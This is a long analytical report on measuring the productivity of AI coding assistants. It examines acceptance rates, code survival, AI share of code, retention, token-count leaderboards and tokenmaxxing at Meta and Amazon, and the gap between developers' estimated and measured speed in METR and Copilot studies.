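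Several explanations for this are compatible with the 33% acceptance rate. Some licence holders may have used Copilot rarely, which would mean more suggestions for everyone else. Developers may have gained a lot from Copilot's chat, which the metric leaves out, or they may have overestimated their savings.

### Reading, checking and repairing

A log records when a developer accepts a suggestion, but not the work around it. To measure that work, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers use the August 2022 version of Copilot on a coding task for up to about 20 minutes. Right afterwards, each participant watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing in each short segment, choosing from 12 activities.

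Checking suggestions took more time than any other activity, 22.4% of the average session. Writing new code took about 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. All the activities that existed only because of Copilot, including waiting for it and writing prompts, took just over half.

That time may not have been wasted, because reading a suggestion can replace writing the code or searching the web for an example. The study had no group working without Copilot, so it can't show whether developers lost time overall. It does show that acceptance rate leaves out much of the work of using autocomplete.

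Developers did some of their checking after pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. Copilot displays suggestions in grey, and programmers sometimes accepted one just to see it with normal code colouring. Others accepted a series of lines because they couldn't judge the first until they had seen the rest. In one session, for example, Copilot proposed a line that called a function it had not yet generated.

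Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted to check later, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. On average, they spent about 3 seconds verifying a suggestion they had put off checking, or 15 seconds when the later checking is included. Mozannar and colleagues therefore argue that accepting suggestions now and checking them later inflates acceptance rates. They recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes.

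Newer studies confirm that developers discard much of what they accept. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers and found that developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. Most completions ended up either nearly intact or gone. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports a much lower survival rate. Of 452 accepted autocomplete suggestions, 13.7% reached the final program intact, and programmers discarded 62.2%.

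Survival rates, like acceptance rates, can't be compared directly across these studies, because the studies differ in their participants, how long they tracked the code and how much a suggestion could be edited and still count as surviving. A suggestion that a developer accepts and later deletes may still have helped by showing them what to write.

A high acceptance rate can also be a sign that people are not checking suggestions enough. In their student study, Hutchison and colleagues mixed wrong suggestions in with the normal ones, such as code that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Students who pressed Tab more often also accepted more of the planted errors, with a correlation of 0.73. This is partly automatic, because anyone who accepts everything will accept the errors too. But the same students did no better on the task. The correlation between their Tab acceptance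 rate and the number of tests their programs passed was −0.10, which is close to zero.

### Net seconds per suggestion

A simple calculation shows how these costs can reverse a comparison between two tools. Let p be the acceptance rate, s the seconds that an accepted suggestion saves in writing, c the seconds spent repairing it, and r the seconds spent reading each suggestion, accepted or not. Then:

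net seconds per suggestion = p(s − c) − r

Here are two invented autocomplete tools. Tool B has the higher acceptance rate, but its suggestions are shorter and need more repair.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (p) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Writing time saved per acceptance (s) | 20 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Repair time per acceptance (c) | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Reading time per suggestion (r) | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
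| Calculation | 0.30 × 16 − 3 | 0.45 × 6 − 3 |
| Net result per suggestion | +1.8 seconds | −0.3 seconds |

Developers accept 50% more suggestions from tool B than from tool A, but over 100 suggestions, tool B wastes half a minute while tool A saves three minutes.

Setting the net result to zero gives the acceptance rate at which a tool breaks even, r ÷ (s − c). For tool A this is 3 ÷ 16, or about 19%. For tool B it is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. An acceptance rate of 30% is therefore good for tool A, while even 45% is poor for tool B, so no single benchmark rate can apply to both.

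Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive essentially the same rule. If a tool shows a suggestion, the developer spends time verifying it, then either edits it (if they accept it) or writes the code themselves (if they don't). If the tool shows nothing, the developer just writes the code. Comparing the two expected times, and adding any time spent waiting for the suggestion to appear, gives the break-even acceptance probability:

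(verification time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time − editing time)

The tool should show a suggestion only if the probability that the developer will accept it is above that threshold. Waiting time counts only when the developer has stopped to wait.

The rule is hard to apply because usage logs directly record only one of the quantities it depends on. The researchers tried to predict verification time from Copilot's logs, but their best model explained only 13% of the variation. They judged editing and writing times even harder to predict, so they predicted only acceptance.

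The calculation also leaves out that a rejected suggestion may give the developer an idea or break their concentration, and that an accepted one may contain a bug that takes hours to find months later. For tool A, one extra hour of debugging would cancel the time saved by 2,000 suggestions.

### A quick signal for tuning autocomplete

Acceptance rate is still useful when the other quantities stay roughly the same. Suppose a vendor randomly gives half its users a slightly improved model, with the same editor, typical suggestion length and rules about when to make suggestions. Reading and writing times should hardly change, so a higher acceptance rate is reasonable evidence that the new model's suggestions are better. The vendor also gets this evidence within days, from ordinary use. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the metric for such incremental comparisons but advise against it when how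 the tool works has changed significantly.

Employers can also use acceptance rate as an early warning, since a tool probably isn't much use if developers accept almost none of its suggestions. Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of the developer-analytics company DX, told LeadDev that the rate was helpful when companies were still asking whether the tools solved real problems. But Tacho strongly advises against treating it as a key productivity signal, and DX's own measurement framework omits it. The rate can also be hard to collect. At BNY Mellon, Chen and colleagues considered using it but could not get reliable figures for all engineers.

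Comparisons between teams are much riskier than comparisons between models. At Zoominfo, acceptance ranged from about 14% to 32% depending on the programming language, so a team's rate could rise without any change in the tool if it moved from web pages to server code. Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) also links acceptance to how often the same developer, and the same project, had accepted suggestions before.

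Even for tuning, trying to maximize acceptance rate can be misleading. In a 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues tested a filter that hides suggestions the developer will probably reject. In past Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, the filter could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and developers had rejected 91.3% of those.

The researchers calculate that the filter would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect this to be an overestimate. Their figures imply about 38%. Of every 100 suggestions, developers accepted 22.5. The filter would have hidden 52.9 suggestions, including 4.6 that developers accepted, leaving 17.9 accepted out of 47.1 shown.

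The acceptance rate would therefore have risen sharply while developers accepted fewer suggestions in total. With tool A's invented times, the filter would still increase the saving from 60 seconds to 145 seconds per 100 original suggestions, because developers would spend much less time reading. But if the filter hid the long suggestions that save the most work, it could do harm, and the acceptance rate would look just as good.

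An easier way to raise the rate is to make suggestions shorter. If a tool makes ten suggestions and the developer accepts three, the rate is 30%. If the tool had split each of those three in half and shown the halves in turn, the developer would have accepted six out of 13, or 46%, for exactly the same code.

Mozannar and colleagues found signs that a system trained to maximize acceptance would favour short suggestions. They trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to score complete and partial solutions to 164 programming problems. When the prompt already contained some of the solution's code, the highest-scoring version was no more than the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was just the first token. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, so data from a different tool might show less of this bias.

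Pairing acceptance rate with other measures makes such tricks easier to spot. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses the "ratio of completed code" as its main metric, which is the share of all characters written that autocomplete inserts. Cutting a suggestion in half doesn't increase this ratio, and hiding useful suggestions lowers it. The paper also tracks how often developers actively dismiss a suggestion, for instance by pressing Escape, as a possible sign of annoyance.

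Managers can also distort the metric by setting a target for it, since developers can meet the target by pressing Tab to accept suggestions and then deleting the code.

### What is left to accept when an agent writes the code

Acceptance rate works for autocomplete because the developer makes many small, similar decisions. Coding agents remove most of these decisions, which is why an agent in GitHub's sample log can add more than 2,000 lines with zero acceptances. Even when an agent asks for approval, one acceptance could cover a single line or a week's worth of work.

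For coding agents, the nearest equivalent to acceptance rate is the share of their code that developers eventually commit. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, puts it at 59.4% overall and 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave the coding to the agent. Users who look less closely at the code have fewer reasons to reject it, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that vibe coding works better. Vibe coding also cost more, a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines compared with $0.92 when the user and the agent wrote code together.

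Repair work also continues after the code is committed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that humans made 87.7% of the later commits that modified agents' code. In the net-seconds formula, much of c now falls after an acceptance would be recorded.

### The share of code written by AI

Many companies now report a different number, the percentage of their code that AI writes. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, Google's figure for new code was 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella put the figure at 20% to 30% for some projects in April 2025.

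Unlike acceptance rate, this measure works for both autocomplete and agents, because it doesn't require the developer to accept individual suggestions. It also gives some indication of how far a company has automated writing code.

Comparing companies is difficult, though, because the percentage of code written by AI might refer to lines typed, committed or merged, and to a whole company or a few projects. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, told NPR in October 2025 that Claude Code wrote most of the code but declined to give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025). Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that if Anthropic considers the share an important measure of automation, it should publish the number and explain exactly how it was measured and what it includes.

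Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Researchers often identify agents' commits by the signatures that some tools leave in them, but developers can remove those signatures. *Agent or Human?* (2026) therefore advises treating counts based on signatures as a lower bound.

Even if the AI share is measured perfectly, the larger problem is that it includes no comparison with work done without AI. Suppose a developer used to merge 1,000 lines a week. If an agent now writes 750 of them and the developer writes 250, the AI share is 75% and the amount of code hasn't changed. If the agent instead writes 3,000 lines on top of the developer's 1,000, the share is still 75%, but there is four times as much code. The employer can't tell from the share how many hours the developer worked or whether any extra lines were worth having. An agent that uses 300 lines where 100 would do also raises the share.

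The measure also can't go above 100%, which some developers have already reached. Cherny said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). His share would stay at 100% whether he switched to an agent that did the same work in half the time or one that took twice as long.

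## Retention, active use and token counts

Coding agents give developers few suggestions to accept, so companies instead measure how many people keep using a tool and how heavily they use it. These metrics are available for every kind of assistant. The case for them is also stronger than the case for acceptance rate, because skilled people presumably wouldn't keep choosing a tool that didn't help them.

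### How companies count users and tokens

An active user is someone who triggers at least one recorded event in a given period, usually a day, a week or a month. The number of active users depends heavily on the period chosen. If 1,000 developers at a company each open an assistant once in a month with 20 working days, the company has 1,000 monthly active users but an average of only 50 active users per working day.

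Retention follows a group of people who started at the same time:

retention after t months = members of the group still active in month t ÷ everyone who started in the group

The number of active users can rise while retention is poor. Suppose a company gives an assistant to another 100 developers every month, and 40 of each group stop using it after their first month. The company has 100 active users in the first month, 160 in the second and 220 in the third. The total has more than doubled, but one-month retention is only 60%.

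A token is typically about four characters of English, though different models split the same text differently. Agents use far more tokens than their visible output suggests, because at each step the model usually rereads the whole session so far. If an agent starts with C tokens of instructions and code, and each of its n steps adds d tokens, the total is:

tokens read = nC + d × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 2,000 at each step, and rereads all of it every time. If it fixes a bug in 10 steps, it reads 190,000 tokens. An agent that takes 20 steps to fix the same bug reads 580,000, about three times as many. Vendors often charge less for the repeated text, but a dashboard that counts it will make the less efficient agent look more heavily used.

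### The case for continued use

Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference. If someone picks one of two available options, they presumably value it at least as much as the other.

Developers are in a good position to make that choice. They know their own work, they can compare the tool with doing a task by hand, and they lose their own time if it's bad. After several months the novelty has worn off and they have seen the tool's usual mistakes. Retention also reflects everything they use the tool for, including jobs that researchers wouldn't think to put in a trial. Daily use is stronger evidence than praise in a survey because it takes more effort. Some developers gave an even stronger signal when they turned down paid work in METR's second trial because they did not want to do without AI.

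The weakness of the argument is that people choose a tool for everything they expect from it, not just for speed. Roughly, a developer will keep using an assistant if this sum is positive:

time they think it saves + ease and enjoyment + gains they expect later + rewards for using it − what they pay for it themselves

Speed affects whether developers keep using an assistant only through their own estimate of the time it saves, which may be wrong. Suppose a developer thinks an assistant saves five minutes on an hour-long task, when it actually adds ten. If it also makes the task less tiring, and the developer would accept 15 extra minutes for that benefit, they would keep using it, and be right to, even after learning that it slows them down.

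### What METR's developers did after the trial

METR's early-2025 trial is a useful test because the researchers measured both speed and continued use. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but usage looked high. In the 44 labelled recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers used it about 84% of the time. Becker and colleagues found that 69% of the developers kept using the Cursor editor after the trial, which corresponds to 11 of the 16 participants. Because the group is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 86%.

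Becker and colleagues call this retention rate impressive. They think the developers were getting some significant value from Cursor, and that misjudging their own speed probably doesn't fully explain why they kept using it. The developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier, but their comments on this were mixed. One said that working with AI felt like less effort, and another that he "didn't really think about some of the problems". A third noticed no difference in effort.

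The 69% figure is also hard to interpret because Cursor is a version of the editor VS Code with AI features added, so someone could keep it as an editor and use the AI only occasionally. Seven of the 16 developers had used Cursor before the trial, so at least four of the 11 who kept using it were newcomers, but the others may have gone back to what they did before. The trial covered only projects that the developers knew well. They may have kept Cursor for other work, such as small new programs, where it did save them time.

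Most of the developers in the trial kept using Cursor after it slowed them down on the work that researchers timed, so an employer can't infer a time saving from retention alone. The trial doesn't show that the developers were wrong to keep using it.

### Other reasons to stay

Ease and enjoyment benefit developers. They may also help employers if developers have more energy for difficult problems or stay longer in their jobs, but how long they keep using the tool doesn't measure either of those. Less effort can also mean less thought, and developers may then understand the resulting code less well.

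It is sensible to keep using a tool that is slow at first if you hope for later gains. GitHub's guide to measuring Copilot's impact cites Microsoft research that users can take 11 weeks to get the full benefit of AI tools. METR's evidence on longer practice is very thin. At first, only one developer in its trial seemed to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was roughly 25% faster with AI. A second developer later corrected a mistake, reporting more than 100 hours of Cursor use beforehand. Including that developer's tasks reduced the estimated speedup to about zero.

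Some use depends on habit and reminders. In a randomized trial of Copilot at Microsoft in 2022 and 2023, reminder emails raised adoption by 26.4% within two weeks, according to GitHub. The emails may have led people to try something useful, but they didn't improve Copilot, and the count of active users would have risen whether or not Copilot helped them.

What continued use shows also depends on who pays. A developer who spends $20 a month of their own money on an assistant presumably gets at least $20 of value from it. If the employer pays $2,000, continued use suggests only that the developer finds the assistant worth the effort of using. One unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in a single month after failing to limit its employees' usage, according to an Axios report that Osmonbekov (2026) cites in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. Each of those employees may have found the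 tool worth using given that they paid nothing for it.

An assistant can also waste the time of its user's colleagues. Toby Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, had told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". In September 2026 he complained that some of them were producing "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that create more work for the people who review them. The senders save time, so they have reason to keep using the assistant. Retention doesn't capture the time reviewers lose, because that loss doesn't affect the senders' choice.

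### GitHub's tests for a rollout

GitHub recommends that companies use engagement and attachment to decide whether to buy Copilot more widely. Its guide divides a rollout into four stages and gives a test for leaving each of the first three.

| Stage | Test for moving on |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | More than 40% of active trial participants would be "very disappointed" to lose Copilot |
| Adoption | More than 80% of the licences are assigned and active, with a neutral or better effect on system-level measures |
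| Optimization | More than 80% of the licences are assigned and active, with documented gains on measures the organization has chosen |

The system-level measures include pull requests per developer, the time to merge them, and how often changes cause failures. The company keeps monitoring in the last stage, which GitHub calls sustained efficiency.

GitHub has a reasonable case for starting with softer evidence. Outcomes such as delivery time and cost change slowly, so a company that waited for them before deciding on a trial might wait a long time. They also depend on staffing and business priorities. By the third stage, GitHub's tests require some improvement in results as well as active licences.

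The first test is fairly easy to pass, however, because it counts only people who are still active. Suppose 100 developers join a trial, 50 are still using Copilot when the survey arrives, and 21 of them would be very disappointed to lose it. The result is 42%, which passes. Counting everyone who joined the trial would give 21%.

The second test requires a neutral or better effect, but GitHub does not require a comparison group without Copilot. A team that merges as many pull requests as it did last quarter could therefore pass even if it would have merged more without Copilot. GitHub warns customers to be careful about inferring causes from these measures.

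GitHub adds that downstream results will improve visibly only if managers direct the time developers save toward particular goals. Otherwise, the extra capacity is likely to spread across many activities. That may well be true, but it makes a disappointing result hard to interpret. Flat delivery figures could mean that Copilot saved no time, or that it saved a lot of time and nobody noticed how developers used it.

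### Leaderboards and quotas in 2026

GitHub's guide treats active use as a step toward results, but in 2026 some of the largest technology companies were rewarding or requiring use itself. Employees began to talk of "tokenmaxxing", which means using as many tokens as possible.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude, that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they consumed. The news site The Information broke the story in April, according to Munis (2026), *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, top users earned titles such as "Token Legend", and some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

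Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter *The Pulse* calculates that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or more than $10,000 per employee. Meta probably gets a discount, but the bill could still have exceeded $100 million, according to the newsletter. *The Pulse* also says that the people at the top of Meta's token leaderboard were producing throwaway work, which anyone could see from their prompts. Meta took the leaderboard down soon after the story came out.

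Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, still defended heavy use. He told Forbes that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive as a result, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. If so, even at the low end of that estimate, the engineer would cost twice as much but produce five times as much, cutting the cost of each unit of output by 60%.

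But this is one manager's estimate for one exceptional person. A very good engineer may use more tokens because they have more good ideas to hand to an agent. If so, a colleague who spent the same amount on tokens would get much less from them. Anyone whose tokens cost as much as their salary has to double their output to break even.

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools each week and tracked token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to Financial Times reporting from May that Tom's Hardware summarizes. Some employees said they were maximizing their token counts with MeshClaw, an in-house agent platform that can start software deployments, sort emails and work with the messaging app Slack.

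Amazon told employees that the usage statistics would not affect performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching anyway. One spoke of "so much pressure to use these tools". Employees also admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the rankings, one of them after management said they weren't using AI enough.

Amazon closed the leaderboard, Kirorank, in May. The official explanation, as reported by 404 Media, was that it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell's remarks to staff fit the employees' version better. He said the leaderboard began with "good intentions" but had added costs because people inflated their token use, according to the Financial Times account in heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. HR Brew quotes him asking staff,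 "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI".

### How a target changes behaviour

These cases illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Two invented developers, Amara and Leon, show how this happens with token counts.

1. At first nobody rewards tokens, so developers use them mainly to get work done. In one month, Amara finishes ten tasks with 40 million tokens and Leon finishes five similar ones with 20 million. The token count ranks them correctly.
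2. The company publishes a leaderboard. Tokens now bring status, or at least some protection from a manager who thinks people use AI too little.
3. Leon wants a higher total. Finishing another five tasks would take him weeks, but it takes five minutes to set an agent to summarize old files overnight.
4. The agent adds 60 million tokens. Leon overtakes Amara with 80 million, although he still finishes five tasks and she still finishes ten.
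5. Management sees total use double from 60 million to 120 million and concludes that adoption is going well. Amara has dropped to second place and has a reason to copy him.

A target can also change the behaviour of people who, unlike Leon, aren't cheating. They might pick a model that uses more tokens, or ask an agent to rename a file when they could do it themselves in seconds. The reward doesn't have to be official, either. Amazon's promise about performance reviews could remove the incentive only for employees who believed it.

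Token counts are particularly easy to inflate because an agent can consume tokens unattended. A weekly-use target is almost as easy to meet, since one trivial prompt a week is enough. Paying developers for finished features would also create some bad incentives, but faking a feature that customers use is much harder than leaving an agent running.

Companies may still have a reason to set a usage target. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Amazon's practice didn't sound healthy, but also that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. If a company simply wants everyone to try an agent, a usage target encourages exactly that, and may be worth some wasted tokens for a few months. It would be a mistake, though, to cite the resulting usage as evidence that the agent helps.

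### Amazon's October warning

On 27 October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers about what it expects of them, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). The memo is more favourable to usage metrics than press coverage suggested, because the coverage concentrated on its warning against tokenmaxxing. Terkowitz says it is best to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. Because those outcomes arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends, some parts of Amazon have instead used token counts, adoption of AI tools, and numbers of code changes and reviews.

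Terkowitz, a vice president and distinguished engineer, calls these metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. Using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. But Terkowitz also reports that the same metrics correlate well with the outputs that matter at Amazon, and expects that to continue for some time.

Both statements can be true. Token counts may track useful output while most people use tokens for useful work, and stop tracking it once people try to raise their counts. But a team with a lot of urgent work may use more tokens and ship more code without getting much help from AI.

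The memo's advice to managers partly deals with this problem. As Osmonbekov reports, Terkowitz suggests that managers look at the people around the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use on a team, to find out why the light users hold back and whether the heavy users' output has risen accordingly. Comparing heavy users' output with their own earlier output controls for lasting differences in skill, but not for an easier project.

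Terkowitz also lets engineers decline to use AI tools. If current tools don't benefit someone's work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document the reasons. This makes the usage figures more informative, since people who could safely stop using the tools are more likely to have a good reason if they continue. But Terkowitz warns in the same memo that engineers risk being left behind if they don't learn to use AI, so some will probably feel that stopping isn't safe.

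### Separating chosen use from rewarded use

How much an employer can learn from continued use depends on who pays for the tool and what happens to people who stop.

| Situation | What continued use suggests |
|---|---|
| The developer pays, and nobody monitors use | The tool is worth at least its price to the developer |
| The employer pays, and nobody monitors use | The tool is worth the developer's effort |
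| The employer pays and requires weekly use | Using the tool is less trouble than missing the target |
| The employer pays and ranks people by tokens | Very little, because some use may exist only for the ranking |

Usage logs can give some hints about which situation applies. If many developers at a company with a weekly target use an assistant exactly once a week, they are probably using it to meet the target. Long agent sessions whose output nobody opens are another warning sign. Neither pattern proves anything about a particular developer, who may have had one good use for the tool that week or run an experiment that failed.

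Changing the incentive is more informative. An employer could drop the target for a few randomly chosen teams, promise not to show managers who uses the tool, and see how much use falls compared with the other teams. That fall would estimate how much use the target had produced. Amazon's closure of Kirorank is a rougher version of the same test. A drop in token use afterwards would suggest how much the leaderboard had added, though new models or prices in the same weeks could also have changed the total.

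Employers could also give each developer a budget to spend on AI, other software or training. Developers who chose AI would be giving up something else they wanted, so their choice would be better evidence of value than free use is. But it would still be evidence of what developers value, and employers would have to measure speed separately.

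## What developers say about their own speed

Developers keep using an assistant partly because they think it saves them time, so it matters how well they can judge this. METR's early-2025 trial is the best test so far because it both asked 16 developers for their estimates and timed their work. Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by an average of 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

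### A gap of about 40 points

The developers' final estimate was 39 percentage points from the measured result, and their forecast was 43 points from it. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the final estimate was 22 points too optimistic. In a post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) calls "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than "AI slows down developers". That seems right for the people in the trial, since they would have overestimated AI's benefit even if its true effect had been zero. But both statements rest on the same 16 developers, who used early-2025 tools on code they knew well.

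The averages also don't show how developers differed. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed down 75% of them, so a few who felt faster may well have been.

Employers can't correct other surveys by subtracting 40 points, because the error depends on how good the tools are as well as on what people believe. In METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI. A developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI saved 20% of their time could have been badly wrong in the spring and about right by the end of the year.

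Experts who weren't in the trial were even more optimistic. METR gave them a detailed description of the study and offered them money for accurate predictions. The 34 economists predicted, on average, that AI would cut task times by 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

### Copilot trials with different results

Developers can also underestimate how much an assistant speeds them up. In the 2022 trial by Peng and colleagues, participants with Copilot took 55.8% less time to write a small server, but on average they estimated their productivity gain at 35%.

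The 35% and 55.8% figures may not measure the same thing. Copilot users averaged 71 minutes and the others 161, so the Copilot users worked roughly 126% faster. A 35% increase in speed would cut the time by only 26%. If participants were thinking of speed, they underestimated Copilot's effect by much more than 21 points.

Participants without Copilot answered the same question after watching a one-minute demonstration video. Their average estimate was also 35%. People who used the tool for an hour or so don't seem to have learned much about the time it saved.

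*Dear Diary* describes a Microsoft trial in which developers new to Copilot used it for three weeks. Their average agreement with the statement "AI coding tools are useful" rose from 2.93 to 3.51, and they came to like the tools more. But *Dear Diary* reports no statistically significant effect on code changes, pull requests or time spent developing.

The benefit developers reported may still have been real. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, because the final groups had only 35 developers with Copilot and 29 without, and many of those with Copilot coded less than they had hoped during the three weeks. Some developers also found Copilot useful for searching for information or thinking through a problem, which counts of code would not measure.

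### Why the estimates go wrong

METR's participants misjudged how working with AI compared overall with working without it, but the minutes they reported for each task agreed closely with their screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 24% by their own reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of at least a third.

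One likely reason is that developers had no good comparison to remember. No developer in METR's trial or the 2022 Copilot trial did the same task both with and without the assistant, so each had to imagine how long a task would have taken the other way.

METR's participants would have had difficulty detecting a slowdown by comparing their own tasks, because the average developer completed only eight or nine with AI and seven without. They expected tasks to take a little under two hours without AI, with a standard deviation of more than an hour. A 19% slowdown adds about 20 minutes to a task of that length, and on a rough calculation, a developer's two averages would differ by more than that by chance about half the time. Some exit interviews also took place as late as six weeks after the developer's last task, when memories had probably faded.

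The lack of a comparison explains why developers misjudge their speed, but not why METR's participants were too optimistic. They may have relied on what they already believed. Their estimate hardly changed between the forecast and the end of the trial, and in the Copilot trial, people who had used the tool gave the same average answer as people who had only seen a video. These results suggest that prior beliefs shaped the estimates, but neither trial tested this directly, for example by giving randomly chosen developers different expectations.

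Another possibility is that developers don't count the time they spend waiting for the AI. Some did other things while they waited, including one who said he "spends time on Twitter". But leaving out the 4% of their time they spent waiting would only reduce the slowdown from 19% to about 14%. Also leaving out the 9% they spent reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output would reduce it to about 4%, which is still far from a 20% saving.

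Developers may also assume they finished a task sooner because it tired them less than usual. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Participants disagreed about whether AI made the work easier, and their comments don't show whether those who found it easier also misjudged their speed more. Effort also can't explain why outside experts made the same mistake.

### METR's 2026 survey

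From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about newer tools. Of these workers, 87 were software engineers, and most of the rest were researchers, academics, PhD students, founders and managers. Half of the 349 regularly used Claude Code.

The survey asked one question about speed and three about the value of people's work to themselves, their team or their managers. Value can rise less than speed if people use AI for tasks that don't matter much.

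| What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed gain from AI, around March 2026 | 3x |
| Value gain from AI, around March 2026 | 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question |
| Value gain in March 2025, looking back | 1.3x |
| Value gain expected in March 2027 | 2.5x |
| Share of salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month | 29% |

METR checked the answers for contradictions. It gave respondents points for problems such as reporting more experience with AI agents than with language models in general, or saying in one answer that AI raised their output and in another that AI lowered it. It then removed the 10 respondents with the most points, out of 359. Only about a third of respondents had no points, but METR considers the answers broadly consistent.

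Consistent answers can still be wrong. Participants in METR's first trial estimated similar speedups before and after it, but the trial measured a slowdown. The survey's figure for March 2025, a value gain of 1.3x, is close to what those participants forecast at about that time, since 24% less time means working about 1.3 times as fast. The survey covers different people and a wider range of work, so its figure may be right for them, but its agreement with the forecasts isn't evidence that it is.

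The sample is another weakness. METR found many respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It paid roughly 70% of participants, an average of $200 each. People who finish a long survey about AI may have unusually strong views on it.

METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff gave more realistic answers because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. They may also have overcorrected, or done work that AI helps with less, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

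METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information about another two. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. These were the most extreme answers, so the review is a reason to distrust very high estimates but is weaker evidence about the medians.

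The 29% salary figure suggests that people value AI tools highly, but nobody had to pay the amount they named, and some respondents named more than their entire estimated salary. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries from each person's employer and location. Employees also don't receive most of the value they produce at work, so even honest answers might not match what the tools are worth to their employers.

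The price people would pay may also reflect benefits other than speed. In the 2022 Copilot trial, Peng and colleagues asked participants for the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27.25 among those who had used Copilot and $16.91 among those who hadn't, even though both groups gave the same estimate of its effect on productivity.

### How the question shapes the answer

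METR's respondents gave a median of 3x when asked about speed and no more than 2x when asked about value. Part of that difference is real, because speed and value are different things. But respondents did not give roughly equivalent answers to two value questions that METR had designed to produce them.

One question was how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The other was what fraction of that value they would have delivered without AI. Someone who answers two months to the first should answer about half to the second, since both imply a 2x gain. If they answer 70% instead, the implied gain falls to 1.4x, even though their work is the same.

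Some survey questions give developers no way to report that a tool wastes time. Suppose a developer knows that their tasks take 10% longer with AI. These are the closest answers they could give in three surveys.

| Survey | What it asked | Closest available answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | How much time Copilot saves per week | "No time savings" |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Agreement with "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot" | Strongly disagree |
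| Becker and colleagues | Change in speed, where 2 is twice as fast and 0.5 is half as fast | About 0.9 |

The survey at BNY Mellon offered no way to report lost time, so developers who were slowed down by Copilot had to give the same answer as those it didn't affect. Its highest option was "2+ hours per week", which groups someone who saves two hours with someone who saves 20. GitHub's researchers used only positive statements about Copilot, and a developer might disagree with the one about speed because Copilot made no difference or because it made them slower.

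One-sided wording can't explain the gap in METR's trial, though, because developers were asked a question that allowed faster and slower answers equally. Even with balanced wording, developers can report a slowdown only if they notice it.

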